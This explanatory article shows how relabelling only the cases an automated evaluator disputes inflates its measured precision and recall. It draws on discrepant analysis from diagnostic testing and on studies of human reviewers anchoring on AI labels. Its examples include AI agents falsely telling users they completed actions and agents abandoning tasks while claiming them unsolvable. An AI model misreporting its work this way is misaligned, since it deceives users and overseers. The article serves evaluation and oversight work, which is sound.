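# When an automated evaluator's flags change the human labels: testing whether its reported accuracy depends on the revised cases

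## How an evaluator comes to change the labels it is scored against

An automated evaluator is a system, often a language model, that reads a case and predicts whether it passes or fails. The case may be a chatbot's answer, a summary of a document, or the transcript of an AI agent working through a task. Teams use evaluators because they have far more cases than people can read. Before relying on an evaluator, a team compares its predictions with the pass/fail labels that people gave to the same cases, and reports how well the two match. Sometimes, though, the evaluator's output leads people to recheck their labels and change some of them, and the team is then scoring the evaluator partly against labels that the evaluator influenced.

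### From first labels to final scores

People label the transcripts before the evaluator runs. In Inspect Scout, an open-source library for exploring and scoring the logs of AI systems, these labels can be stored in a plain file that pairs each transcript's ID with the value the evaluator should return, true or false. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the library's documentation page on the subject, describes a feedback loop based on this file. The developer runs the evaluator, sees its output next to the human value for each transcript, adjusts the prompt and runs the evaluator again.

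Then someone takes a second look at only the cases where the evaluator differs from the original label, which is the human label before anyone acted on the evaluator's output. This is called a disagreement review. Some of the mismatches turn out to be the evaluator's mistakes. In others, the labeller seems to have made a mistake, so the team changes the label. Finally, the team computes precision and recall on the new labels.

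*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a real case in which an evaluator judges whether a response is jailbroken, meaning that the model complied with a request it should have refused. The evaluator disagreed with the labellers' first pass on 84 responses. It had flagged 10 that they had cleared and missed 74 that they had marked as jailbroken. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They changed 2 of the 10 labels and 16 of the 74, and the final error rates for each domain are based on the revised labels.

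### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

The evaluator's job is to find failures, so "fail" counts as the positive class and a flag is a prediction that the case is a fail. Each case then lands in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

- true positive (TP): the evaluator flags the case and the human label is fail;
- false positive (FP): the evaluator flags the case and the human label is pass;
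- false negative (FN), or miss: the evaluator passes the case and the human label is fail;
- true negative (TN): the evaluator passes the case and the human label is pass.

Three ratios summarise the table.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that match a human fail.

Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of human fails that the evaluator flags.

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of human passes that the evaluator flags.

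Suppose a team has 200 transcripts of an AI agent handling requests. A transcript is a fail if the agent tells the user it has done something that it has not done. People label 30 of the transcripts fail and 170 pass, and the evaluator flags 36.

| | Human label: fail | Human label: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 22 (TP) | 14 (FP) | 36 |
| Evaluator passes | 8 (FN) | 156 (TN) | 164 |
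| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Precision is 22/36 (61.1%), recall is 22/30 (73.3%), and the false-positive rate is 14/170 (8.2%). The evaluator agrees with the labellers on 178 of the 200 transcripts (89%), but an evaluator that never flagged anything would agree on 85%. Because agreement can be this high without catching a single fail, people report precision and recall when fails are rare.

Every one of these cells depends on the human label. A "false positive" is a case that the evaluator flagged and the labeller did not, and calling it false assumes that the labeller was right. If someone changes the label from pass to fail, the flag becomes a true positive, though the evaluator has done nothing different.

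In the example, the team thinks 14 false positives is rather a lot, so it rereads those 14 transcripts but not the 8 misses. This is a one-sided review, meaning a disagreement review limited to cases that the evaluator flagged and people had passed. The reviewers decide that 10 of the 14 are fails after all and change those labels to fail. These 10 are the revised cases, and all 200 labels after the change are the revised labels.

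### Human labels do contain errors

The ten changes may all be correct, so they aren't necessarily cheating. Refusing to fix a plainly wrong label would not protect the integrity of the test.

Labels are wrong often enough to matter, and a review can show this without an evaluator choosing the cases. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a manual review of 600 pathology reports, of which 300 were labeled "reportable" (to a cancer registry) and 300 were not. Reviewers went through all 600 in three independent passes. The estimated share of reportable reports fell from 50% to 39.8%, which suggests that about a fifth of the "reportable" labels were wrong. Only one report changed from not reportable to reportable. The reviewers also disagreed on some reports, with one counting 247 as reportable and another 219.

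The fullest evidence for language-model evaluators comes from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, EMNLP 2025), which covers factual consistency, meaning whether a generated text agrees with its source text. The researchers took 160 examples from each of four existing datasets, 640 in all. Four language models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) labelled every example under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged their probabilities to get one joint prediction. Where that prediction differed from the dataset's label, two of the paper's authors annotated the example again without seeing either label. They worked separately at first, then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

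In one obvious labeling error, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labeled the generated text inconsistent. The models assigned a probability of 0.98 that it was consistent, and the experts agreed that it was.

| Dataset | Task | Models disagree with label | Label wrong | Lower bound for whole dataset |
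|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

So between 6% and 21% of the sampled examples had the wrong label. The caption to the paper's first figure loosely describes these percentages as the share of errors that the models detected. The last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small samples.

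The label was wrong in about 62% of the disagreements in BEGIN, but in only about 28% of those in PAWS (the fourth column divided by the third). A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a label again, but not enough reason to change it without checking. The models' confidence helps to sort the disagreements, since more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors when confidence exceeded 95%.

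The experts did not review cases where the models and the label agreed, so the error rates leave out any error they shared. The experts' own judgements were also less firm than the term "gold" for the final labels suggests. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of the examples they annotated, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.486 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Discussion raised kappa to 0.851. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, had already asked who gets to decide that an annotation is incorrect. Having better-qualified people review the labels is one answer, though not a final one.

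### Better labels and a fair score are different aims

A team that reopens its labels may want better labels, perhaps to train on them or to report how often the agent really fails, or it may want a fair estimate of how good the evaluator is. A disagreement review serves the first aim well. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a reader would have found known label errors in about 13% of examples chosen at random, compared with roughly 46% of the disagreements. If expert hours are scarce, they are best used on the disagreements.

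The second aim requires choosing which labels to review without regard to the evaluator's verdicts. A disagreement review selects only the labels that differ from those verdicts, so when there are only two possible labels, every change makes a label match the evaluator's verdict.

Nahum and colleagues pursue both aims with the same set of labels. After correcting the labels, they scored nine models on the old and new versions. GPT-4, one of the four models that had picked out the suspect examples, rose from 0.81 to 0.93 in ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one. The researchers conclude that many of the language models' supposed mistakes were really label errors. That is probably right, since the experts worked blind and could not favour the models on purpose. GPT-4o, which had no part in picking examples from these four datasets,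 also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, so the gain is not confined to the models that did the flagging. But GPT-4o comes from the same developer as GPT-4 and may well share its mistakes. Two smaller models, fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, fell slightly, perhaps because they had learned the old labelling errors, or perhaps because the new labels lean towards the way large language models read a text. We cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and how much of GPT-4's gain would survive a review of all 640 examples is unknown.

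*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two aims can also be kept apart. The paper compares an inexpensive automated judge, JEV, with GPT-6 and others on public benchmarks. In a subset of 990 items, JEV or GPT-6 disputed the benchmark's label on 183, and members of the research team judged all of these again, blind. On the 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard correctness questions, the humans sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. The main accuracy figures still use the labels that came with the benchmarks, and the paper lists among its limitations that the 183 items were selected by judge disagreement rather than at random.

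### A corrected mistake or a new definition of "fail"

A changed label may correct an error or reflect a new definition of failure. Two flagged transcripts in the invented example show the difference. In one, the agent writes that it has sent an email, but the log contains no attempt to send one. The labeller overlooked this, so changing the label to a fail corrects a mistake under the team's existing definition. In the other, the agent says it has "gone through" a long file after opening only the first half. The labeller noticed this but let it pass, because the guidelines covered actions the agent had not taken at all and did not mention exaggeration. The team then decides that exaggeration should count as a failure. That may be a sensible change to the definition, but the original label was not wrong.

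An audit of language-model judges shows how easily one passes for the other. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the reference label recorded whether an answer had adopted a particular false claim planted by the researchers. Human reviewers examined 25 answers that had avoided the planted claim and that a judge had flagged anyway. None was a genuine false alarm. Only 2, however, were mistakes in the label. In 22 the judge had found some other error in the answer, and 1 was unclear. For those 22 the label was correct on its own terms, and the judge was answering a broader question. A team that relabelled all of them as fails would be adopting the judge's definition, and might well describe what it had done as cleaning the data. (The reviewers drew the 25 from a targeted queue, and the paper does not offer them as an estimate of how common such cases are.)

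Label definitions also change without an evaluator's influence. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade model outputs and observed what they called "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output in which even one extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. The same thing can happen in a disagreement review, but there the evaluator's flags determine which borderline cases people think about.

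*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, includes a change of this kind in a worked example. The researchers built an evaluator to detect refusals by AI agents. In the validation results, they noticed agents that abandoned a task and claimed it could not be solved. They widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include this behaviour, then compared the evaluator with the validation set again. The wider definition is arguably better, but every label given under the old wording needs checking against the new one before the second comparison means the same as the first.

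The same applies to the 200 transcripts. Correcting a mistake affects one transcript, but a new definition of "fail" affects all of them, including the 164 that the evaluator passed, some of which may contain exaggerations that nobody has gone back to look for. If the team applies the new definition only to flagged transcripts, the answer key ends up with two definitions, and the evaluator's flags determine which transcripts are held to the stricter one. To tell corrections from changes of definition, the team can keep the guidelines as they stood when labelling began and check whether each revised transcript was already a fail under them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document images, the project lead read every doubtful or negative judgement and a sample of the positive ones, both to correct individual annotations and to find where the criteria needed revising.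 The audit counted documents that stayed ambiguous separately from both errors and correct labels.

Suppose the team had agreed in advance to act on flags without a human check if precision reached 80%. The evaluator's precision is 61.1% on the original labels and 88.9% on the revised ones, so it passes only after the revision. The difference comes from ten labels, all of which the team reopened because the evaluator had flagged them. Anyone reading the 88.9% figure has to ask whether the evaluator would still pass if it had played no part in the labels.

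## Why reviewing only the disagreements improves the scores

In the running example, precision rose from 61.1% to 88.9% after the team reread 14 flags and changed ten labels. Changing the label on any of those 14 flags would have raised precision, whether or not the change was correct. This follows from the four cells of the confusion matrix.

### What one changed label does to the table

A disagreement review rechecks only the false positives and the misses. With two possible labels, changing the human label turns a false positive into a true positive and a miss into a true negative. No agreement can become a disagreement, because nobody rechecks the true positives and true negatives.

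Suppose the reviewers change the labels of k false positives and m misses. The scores on the revised labels are then:

Precision = (TP + k) / (TP + FP)

Recall = (TP + k) / (TP + FN + k − m)

False-positive rate = (FP − k) / (FP + TN − k + m)

Relabelling can't alter the number of flags, which is the denominator of precision, so every changed flag raises precision by the same amount (one thirty-sixth, or 2.8 percentage points, in the example). Recall rises because k is added to both its numerator and its denominator, which increases any fraction below 1 (22/30 becomes 23/31). Recall also rises when a miss becomes a true negative, because only the denominator shrinks. The false-positive rate falls because k is subtracted from both its numerator and its denominator (14/170 becomes 13/169), and m is added to the denominator.

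So precision and recall can only rise or stay the same, and the false-positive rate can only fall or stay the same. A score stays the same if the changes don't affect it or if it has already reached its limit. For example, precision doesn't change when reviewers change only misses. With k = 10 and m = 0, the team's precision is 32/36 (88.9%), its recall is 32/40 (80.0%) and its false-positive rate is 4/160 (2.5%).

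The proof assumes that the evaluator stays the same. If the developer edits its prompt between the two scorings, the flags change and the scores can rise or fall. The proof also assumes that there are only two labels. With a third, such as "unclear", a reviewer could move a case from one kind of disagreement to another.

### Letting a coin decide

The proof holds whether or not the label changes are correct. For example, a coin flip could replace the reviewers' decision on each of the 14 false positives, with heads changing the label to fail and tails leaving it alone. On average, seven labels would change.

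| Who settles the 14 disputed flags | Labels changed | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 61.1% | 73.3% | 8.2% |
| A coin | 7 (average) | 80.6% | 78.4% | 4.3% |
| The team's reviewers | 10 | 88.9% | 80.0% | 2.5% |
| Someone who always sides with the evaluator | 14 | 100% | 81.8% | 0% |

The evaluator needed at least seven label changes to meet the team's threshold of 80% precision. Deciding each change by coin flip would produce that many about 60% of the time, so the evaluator would probably have passed even if no one had read a transcript.

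The scores improve because the team reviews only the disagreements. Tossing a coin to decide labels does not in itself favor the evaluator. If the team tossed it for all 200 labels, about half of the 36 flags would land on fails, for a precision of about 50%. Recall would fall to about 18%, because the coin would label roughly 100 transcripts as fails and the evaluator would have flagged only about 18 of them.

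The coin flip is a useful baseline, and we can calculate its effect on precision without a simulation. On average, it turns half of the false positives into true positives, which closes half the gap between the original precision and 100%. In the example, the gap is 38.9 points, so the coin flip would raise precision by 19.4 points. The real review raised it by 27.8, or 8.3 more than the coin flip.

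It would be a mistake to conclude that the reviewers were barely better than chance. A careful reader who found seven real mistakes among the 14 would produce exactly the coin's scores. The baseline shows how large a gain a review can produce with no information in it at all, and the quality of the reviewers has to be established some other way. (Reviewers who can see the flag and are swayed by it could land anywhere up to the bottom row of the table.)

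Real reviewers sometimes change more labels than coin flips would, and sometimes fewer. In the AI Security Leaderboard's review of 84 disputed labels, coin flips would have changed about 42, and the reviewers changed 18. They upheld most of the original labels, which limits how much the review could have inflated the scores. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, experts overturned more labels than coin flips would have in BEGIN and fewer in PAWS. None of these counts shows whether the individual changes were right.

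### How laboratories came to do the same thing

Microbiologists argued about this problem in the 1990s. To test for an organism such as *Chlamydia trachomatis*, laboratories tried to grow it from a specimen in cell culture. Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. The newer DNA-amplification tests, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copy the organism's genetic material until there is enough to detect, and they could find infections that culture missed.

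This made culture an awkward reference standard, because each time the new test found an infection that culture had missed, the laboratory had to count it as a false positive. Laboratories usually dealt with this by running one or more further tests on the specimens that were positive by the new test and negative by culture. If the further tests confirmed the infection, the laboratory reclassified the person as infected and recalculated the scores. This is discrepant analysis, and in this form it is a one-sided review with a laboratory test in place of the second reader. Retesting every specimen would have been fairer but much more expensive.

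Laboratories report sensitivity (recall) and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate). *Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) uses an invented set of 1,000 specimens to show how the procedure affects both. Against the reference test, the new test has 155 true positives, 15 false negatives, 40 false positives and 790 true negatives.

| What happens to the 40 discrepant results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
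|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Settled by a coin toss | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| Settled by discrepant analysis | 92.8% | 99.7% |

The last row corresponds to reclassifying 38 of the 40. The coin reclassifies 20, which produces about half of the gain in specificity. Precision, also calculated from McAdam's counts, rises more than specificity, from 79.5% on the original results to 89.7% after the coin and 99.0% after discrepant analysis.

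In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated the bias from reviewing only the disagreements for different combinations of tests. They found that it usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. Its size and direction vary predictably with the sensitivity and specificity of the new, comparison and confirmatory tests. The share of abnormal specimens also matters, especially for sensitivity and precision when that share is low.

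The coin raises the scores more when fails are rare. In the running example, only 15% of the transcripts are fails, and the coin adds 19 points of precision and 5 of recall. If the same evaluator runs on 100 fails and 100 passes, it flags about 73 of the fails and 8 of the passes, and the coin changes four labels. Precision then goes from 90% to 95% and recall from 73% to 74%. When fails are rare, false positives make up a large share of the flags, so settling them in the evaluator's favour has a large effect. Teams that look for rare failures will therefore tend to see their scores inflated more.

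The confirmatory test can also be worse than a coin toss if it repeats the new test's mistakes. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* discusses four studies that used PCR-based tests to settle disagreements between a PCR-based panel and conventional methods. The review did not count these tests as independent, even though they looked for different molecular targets, and predicted that they would favour the panel. They generally did when the panel was positive and the conventional method negative. When the results were reversed, they more often agreed with the conventional method, so they weren't simply repeating the panel's results. Perhaps PCR finds more of everything, which would favour whichever method had reported a positive. A second language model used to settle disagreements with the first could likewise share its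 errors.

### The case for discrepant analysis

Scoring the new test against culture alone is also biased, so showing that discrepant analysis is biased does not settle which method to use. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compared the two biases under conditions suited to testing for chlamydia. For specificity, the bias of discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that of culture. For sensitivity, which method was less biased depended critically on whether culture's own specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

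A small invented example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose 100 of 2,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70 of them. The new test detects 90, including 63 of culture's 70 and 27 of the 30 that culture missed. To keep things simple, the new test has no false positives and the confirmatory test is never wrong. The new test's true sensitivity is 90% throughout, and only the number of the 1,900 uninfected people who test positive by culture varies.

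| Culture's false positives | Culture's specificity | Sensitivity against culture | Sensitivity after discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% (63/70) | 92.8% (90/97) |
| 2 | 99.9% | 87.5% (63/72) | 90.9% (90/99) |
| 19 | 99.0% | 70.8% (63/89) | 77.6% (90/116) |

In the top row, culture gives the right answer and discrepant analysis gives a wrong one. The three infections that both tests missed are left out of the count, so the laboratory divides by 97 instead of 100. Two false positive culture results are enough to make discrepant analysis the more accurate method. The new test is correctly negative on those two people, but the laboratory counts both results as misses. Discrepant analysis does not correct this error, since it retests only specimens on which the new test was positive. By the bottom row, both figures are far too low, but the one from discrepant analysis is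 closer to the truth.

For specificity, the example agrees with Green and colleagues. The true value is 100%. Scoring against culture gives 98.6%, because the 27 infections that only the new test found count as false positives. Discrepant analysis brings the value back to 100%.

This works only if the confirmatory test is good. If the new test in the top row had 40 false positives and the confirmatory test repeated all of them, the true specificity would be 97.9%. Comparison with culture would give 96.5%, which is then closer to the truth than the 100% that discrepant analysis would still give.

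### Hadgu's answer

The most persistent critic was Alula Hadgu of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), he rejected the claim that discrepant analysis typically gives less biased estimates of specificity than culture does. Using a published example he called typical, he showed that the procedure could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter in the clinic.

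Hadgu also argued that, whatever the size of the bias, a study of a new test should not use that test to determine who has the disease. Discrepant analysis breaks this rule because the choice of which specimens to retest depends on the new test's results. He therefore considered the method unscientific as well as biased, and opposed using it for any diagnostic or screening test.

Critics had argued against discrepant analysis in leading journals for some time, with limited effect on practice. In *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), an editorial in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology*, Hadgu endorsed McAdam's coin-toss commentary and complained that the journal had published more than 100 articles using the method in six or seven years.

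Hadgu's principle is good for designing a study. If the evaluator's output doesn't affect which labels people reopen, nobody has to work out afterwards how much that influence raised its score. But the principle can't show which of two existing numbers is closer to the truth. His example shows that discrepant analysis can overstate performance badly under realistic conditions, but the defence of the method doesn't depend on this being impossible. The comparison by Green and colleagues covers only one infection and one reference test with unusually few false positives, whereas human labels for AI transcripts may have many errors in both directions.

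### Why neither figure is always nearer the truth

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, wrote out the algebra behind the dispute. Put in terms of transcripts, the labellers' errors fall into four groups:

- a: real fails that the evaluator flagged and the labellers passed;
- b: real fails that the evaluator and the labellers both passed;
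- c: real passes that the evaluator flagged and the labellers failed;
- d: real passes that the evaluator passed and the labellers failed.

Let F be the number of real fails and T the number of those that the evaluator flagged, so that true recall is T/F. Recall on the original labels is

(T − a + c) / (F − a − b + c + d).

This can be above or below T/F. The errors can cancel out, but they can also distort the result badly. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that appears to be only 67.1% sensitive because of errors in the reference test.

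A disagreement review can find only the errors in a and d. If it covers both the false positives and the misses, and the reviewers never err, a and d become zero and recall becomes

(T + c) / (F − b + c).

This recall can't be lower than the true value, T/F, because c adds equally to the numerator and denominator, while b reduces the denominator. Precision can't end up too low either. Even a flawless review therefore gives only upper limits on the evaluator's recall and precision, and these equal the true values only if b and c are zero. A one-sided review leaves d in place, so its recall may still be too low. In the running example, if three of the eight unread misses were really passes, correcting them would raise recall from 80.0% to 86.5%.

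The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against using figures revised in this way. Its guidance on reporting diagnostic studies includes an example with 220 subjects whose true condition is known, so both sets of scores can be checked. The new test and an imperfect comparison test disagree on nine subjects, and a perfect third test shows that the new test was right on eight of them.

| | Original comparison | After revision | Truth |
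|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% (40/44) | 97.8% (45/46) | 86.3% (44/51) |
| Specificity | 97.2% (171/176) | 100% (174/174) | 99.4% (168/169) |

All eight changes were correct, and they cut the number of wrong results in the answer key from 15 to 7. Even so, the sensitivity estimate went from about 5 points too high to more than 11 points too high, while the specificity estimate moved closer to the true value. The problem was that both tests agreed and were wrong on seven subjects, six of whom had the condition and should have counted as misses.

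The FDA calls agreement after such a revision "apparent", because it isn't clear what the new test is agreeing with. Some results in the revised table come from the comparison test and others from the third test.

The review does show that the new test was right more often than the comparison test on these 220 subjects. Where the two tests agree, they are right or wrong together, and where they disagreed, the new test was right by eight cases to one. A review that covers only one kind of disagreement may not show even that much. The team's reviewers sided with the evaluator on ten of the 14 flags, but they never read the eight misses. If the labellers were right about all eight, they were right in 12 of the 22 disagreements and the evaluator in ten.

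### When the original labels make an evaluator look too weak

If a team leaves its labels unrevised and reports the original scores, it can badly understate the evaluator's accuracy. A simulation in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, part of the DESTINY project's online material, shows by how much.

The simulation models automated document classification, where the positive class is a relevant document rather than a fail. Each simulated human coder has an 80% chance of classifying each of 100 documents correctly. Two coders classify every document and a third settles their disagreements, which gives the "gold standard" labels. One simulated language model is slightly better than a single coder, at 84%, and another is slightly worse, at 76%.

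In the published run, the better model's true recall was 0.81, but its recall measured against the gold-standard labels was 0.63. When the simulation replaced every disputed label with the true one, measured recall returned to 0.81. For the worse model, the corresponding figures were 0.77, 0.63 and 0.79. The run contained only 31 relevant documents, so a single document changes recall by about 0.03, and the difference between 0.77 and 0.79 could easily be chance.

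We can calculate the average result from the probabilities in the code, without relying on a single run. The figures below are for the better model when a fifth of the documents are relevant. In the last column, a fourth coder reviews the disagreements and, like the other three, is right 80% of the time.

| | Truth | Gold-standard labels | Disputes settled by the truth | Disputes settled by a fourth coder |
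|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% | 62% | 86% | 84% |
| Precision | 57% | 55% | 61% | 68% |

Scoring against the gold-standard labels understates the model's recall by more than 20 points, even though the labels are right about 90% of the time and are more accurate than the model. This happens because irrelevant documents are so common. The labels wrongly mark about 8 of the 80 irrelevant documents as relevant, and the model correctly leaves out 7 of those, but each one counts as a miss.

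Giving the disputed cases their correct labels makes measured recall slightly too high, as the algebra shows it must. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research gives the same explanation, that the correction fixes human errors where the model disagreed but leaves the errors that the two share. On average, recall is too high by about 2 points for the better model and 4 for the worse one (80% against a true 76%). If the team cares about recall, correcting the labels is therefore a large improvement for the better model.

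For the fourth coder, reviewing the disagreements makes recall almost exactly right, but only because different errors happen to cancel. Precision becomes less accurate, going from 2 points too low on the original labels to 11 points too high, because the coder wrongly confirms a fifth of the model's many false alarms.

These averages also assume that the model and the coders make their mistakes independently, but they probably find many of the same documents hard. Reviewing only the disagreements misses the mistakes they share. As a result, the original labels understate the model's accuracy by less than these averages suggest, and the corrected labels overstate it by more.

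### Which precision is nearer the truth in the example

The evaluator's true precision on the 200 transcripts is the share of its 36 flagged transcripts that are real fails. If the 22 flags on which the evaluator and the labellers agreed are all real fails, and the four that the reviewers left as passes are real passes, true precision depends only on how many of the ten label changes were right. If five were right, it is 27/36, or 75%, halfway between the original 61.1% and the revised 88.9%. The revised figure is closer to the true precision if six or more were right, and the original is closer if four or fewer were.

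But the 22 agreed flags may also contain mistakes. Suppose that four of them are really passes, which the evaluator and the labellers both got wrong, and that the reviewers did fairly well, getting eight of their ten changes right. True precision is then 26/36, or 72.2%, which is 11 points above the original figure and 17 below the revised one, so the original is nearer. Reported precision rises by 27.8 points in all of these cases, so the team can't use the rise to tell them apart.

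## Running the label review so that its influence can be measured

Reopening only disputed labels favours the evaluator even when reviewers judge every transcript on its merits. The people who reread the 14 transcripts also knew that the evaluator had flagged them, so they may have gone along with its verdict without finding anything wrong. We can't calculate this second influence from the confusion matrix, because it depends on how people behave, but a team can measure it if reviewers commit to a label before they learn what the evaluator predicted.

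### How far people follow a label they can see

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they are shown. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested for it in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators matched quotes from community conversations to a list of themes, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw only the quote, while others also saw themes suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the form. Five people annotated each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

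Annotators readily adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The language models' reported performance rose significantly when the researchers scored them against the assisted labels. Easier quotes can't explain the rise, because the quotes were the same with and without suggestions.

A supervisor would have had trouble noticing the suggestions' influence. Annotators who saw suggestions did not rush, failed basic comprehension checks no more often than the others, and generally reported understanding the task better. But the themes were open to interpretation, and annotators often disagreed about them even without suggestions. The unsent email in the running example is less open to interpretation, so a suggestion has less room to influence its label.

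*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. Judges working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Judges who saw GPT-4o's label and could edit it matched it for 72% of 4,165 sentences. The two groups of sentences came from different topics, which may explain some of the 16-point difference.

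The paper's confusion matrices also let us work out how often people agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels:

| GPT-4o's label | Agreement from scratch | Agreement when editing |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| Full support | 66% | 76% |

Agreement rose most for "partial support", the label that requires the most judgement. People still overruled what they took to be gross errors. The share of sentences that GPT-4o labelled "full support" and the human labelled "no support" was 5.9% when people labelled from scratch and 6.3% when they edited GPT-4o's labels.

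Higher agreement could also mean that GPT-4o's labels helped people correct their own mistakes. An independent judge relabelled 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. In the first group, the judge matched GPT-4o on 51% of these sentences and the original human on 31%, so following GPT-4o would often have been an improvement. But if the editors had mainly accepted GPT-4o's good labels and rejected its bad ones, the judge should have matched the humans more often than GPT-4o on the disputes that remained. Instead, the judge matched GPT-4o on 52% of those and the human on 37%. The editors therefore don't seem to have been very selective, although this rests on one judge and two sets of topics.

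The work required to make a correction also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, so a team can't rely on them as a substitute for hiding the verdict.

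A review interface can make it very easy to agree with automatic labels. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied automatic labels for traces, the step-by-step records of AI agents at work. One author reviewed 90 traces with the automatic labels on screen, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in one step instead of answering each question separately. The same author had also chosen which traces to review.

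The researchers then had two annotators label 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any existing labels. Like the first reviewer, both annotators matched the automatic label every time on whether the agent's final answer was correct, so showing the first reviewer the labels did no detectable harm on that question. Whether the agent had really checked its work was harder to judge. The first reviewer agreed with that label on 83% of traces, and the blind annotators agreed on 78% and 68%. The first reviewer judged a different set of traces, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the visible labels.

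Some annotators judge each case for themselves. In *Using Text Classification to Improve Annotation Quality by Improving Annotator Consistency* (Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues, 2020), three annotators sorted 730 Japanese newspaper editorials by whether they substantively addressed the nuclear power debate. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each annotator's labels, then asked the annotator to reconsider only the labels that differed from the classifier's. The screen showed both labels.

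On average, the annotators reconsidered 11% of their labels and changed 46% of those. Coin tosses would have changed about as many, but 71% of the annotators' changes matched the labels of the instructor who had trained them. If they had always adopted the classifier's label, they would have matched the instructor on only 52% to 56% of the disputed editorials, depending on the annotator, so they were clearly choosing when to follow it.

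Two of the annotators then did another round that included editorials on which the classifier had agreed with them. The researchers told them that a classifier disagreed with every label. According to the results table, the annotators changed 73 of the 155 labels the classifier had actually disagreed with (47%) and 20 of the 205 it had agreed with (10%). So being told of a disagreement was rarely enough to change their minds. Of those 20 labels, 11 had matched the instructor's before the change and 9 did afterwards, so the changes did not improve them.

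That result is reassuring, but this classifier gave only a yes or no. A language model can also give a written argument for its verdict, and a good argument may sway reviewers more than a bare verdict would.

### Persuasion or missed context

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that lists the facts established in a medical consultation and grades each as critical, supporting or peripheral. The pipeline flags the clinical note if a critical fact is missing. A physician co-author graded 24 of the facts without seeing the pipeline's grades. Ten of those facts had triggered the flagging rule, and the physician graded only one of the ten as critical.

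The physician's grade differed from the pipeline's on 15 of the 24 facts. Later that day, the physician reconsidered those 15 with the pipeline's grade and reasoning on screen. Afterwards, the physician rated six of the ten flagged facts as critical.

The researchers attributed the difference to context that the physician had missed in the quick blind pass. The physician had graded all 24 facts in under eight minutes, or about 20 seconds each, although each came with a full consultation transcript. One fact was that the patient had been coughing a lot for two days, which suggests a blood clot in the lungs when combined with the findings in the patient's calf but looks minor without them. The physician kept ten of the 15 disputed grades, including those for a patient's age and for normal pulse examinations.

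But the pipeline's reasoning may also have persuaded the physician. In all five changes, the physician adopted the pipeline's grade. The physician had helped to design the system being checked, and nobody argued for a lower grade. The physician did not review facts on which the two already agreed, so agreement could not fall. It rose from 9 of 24 facts to 14.

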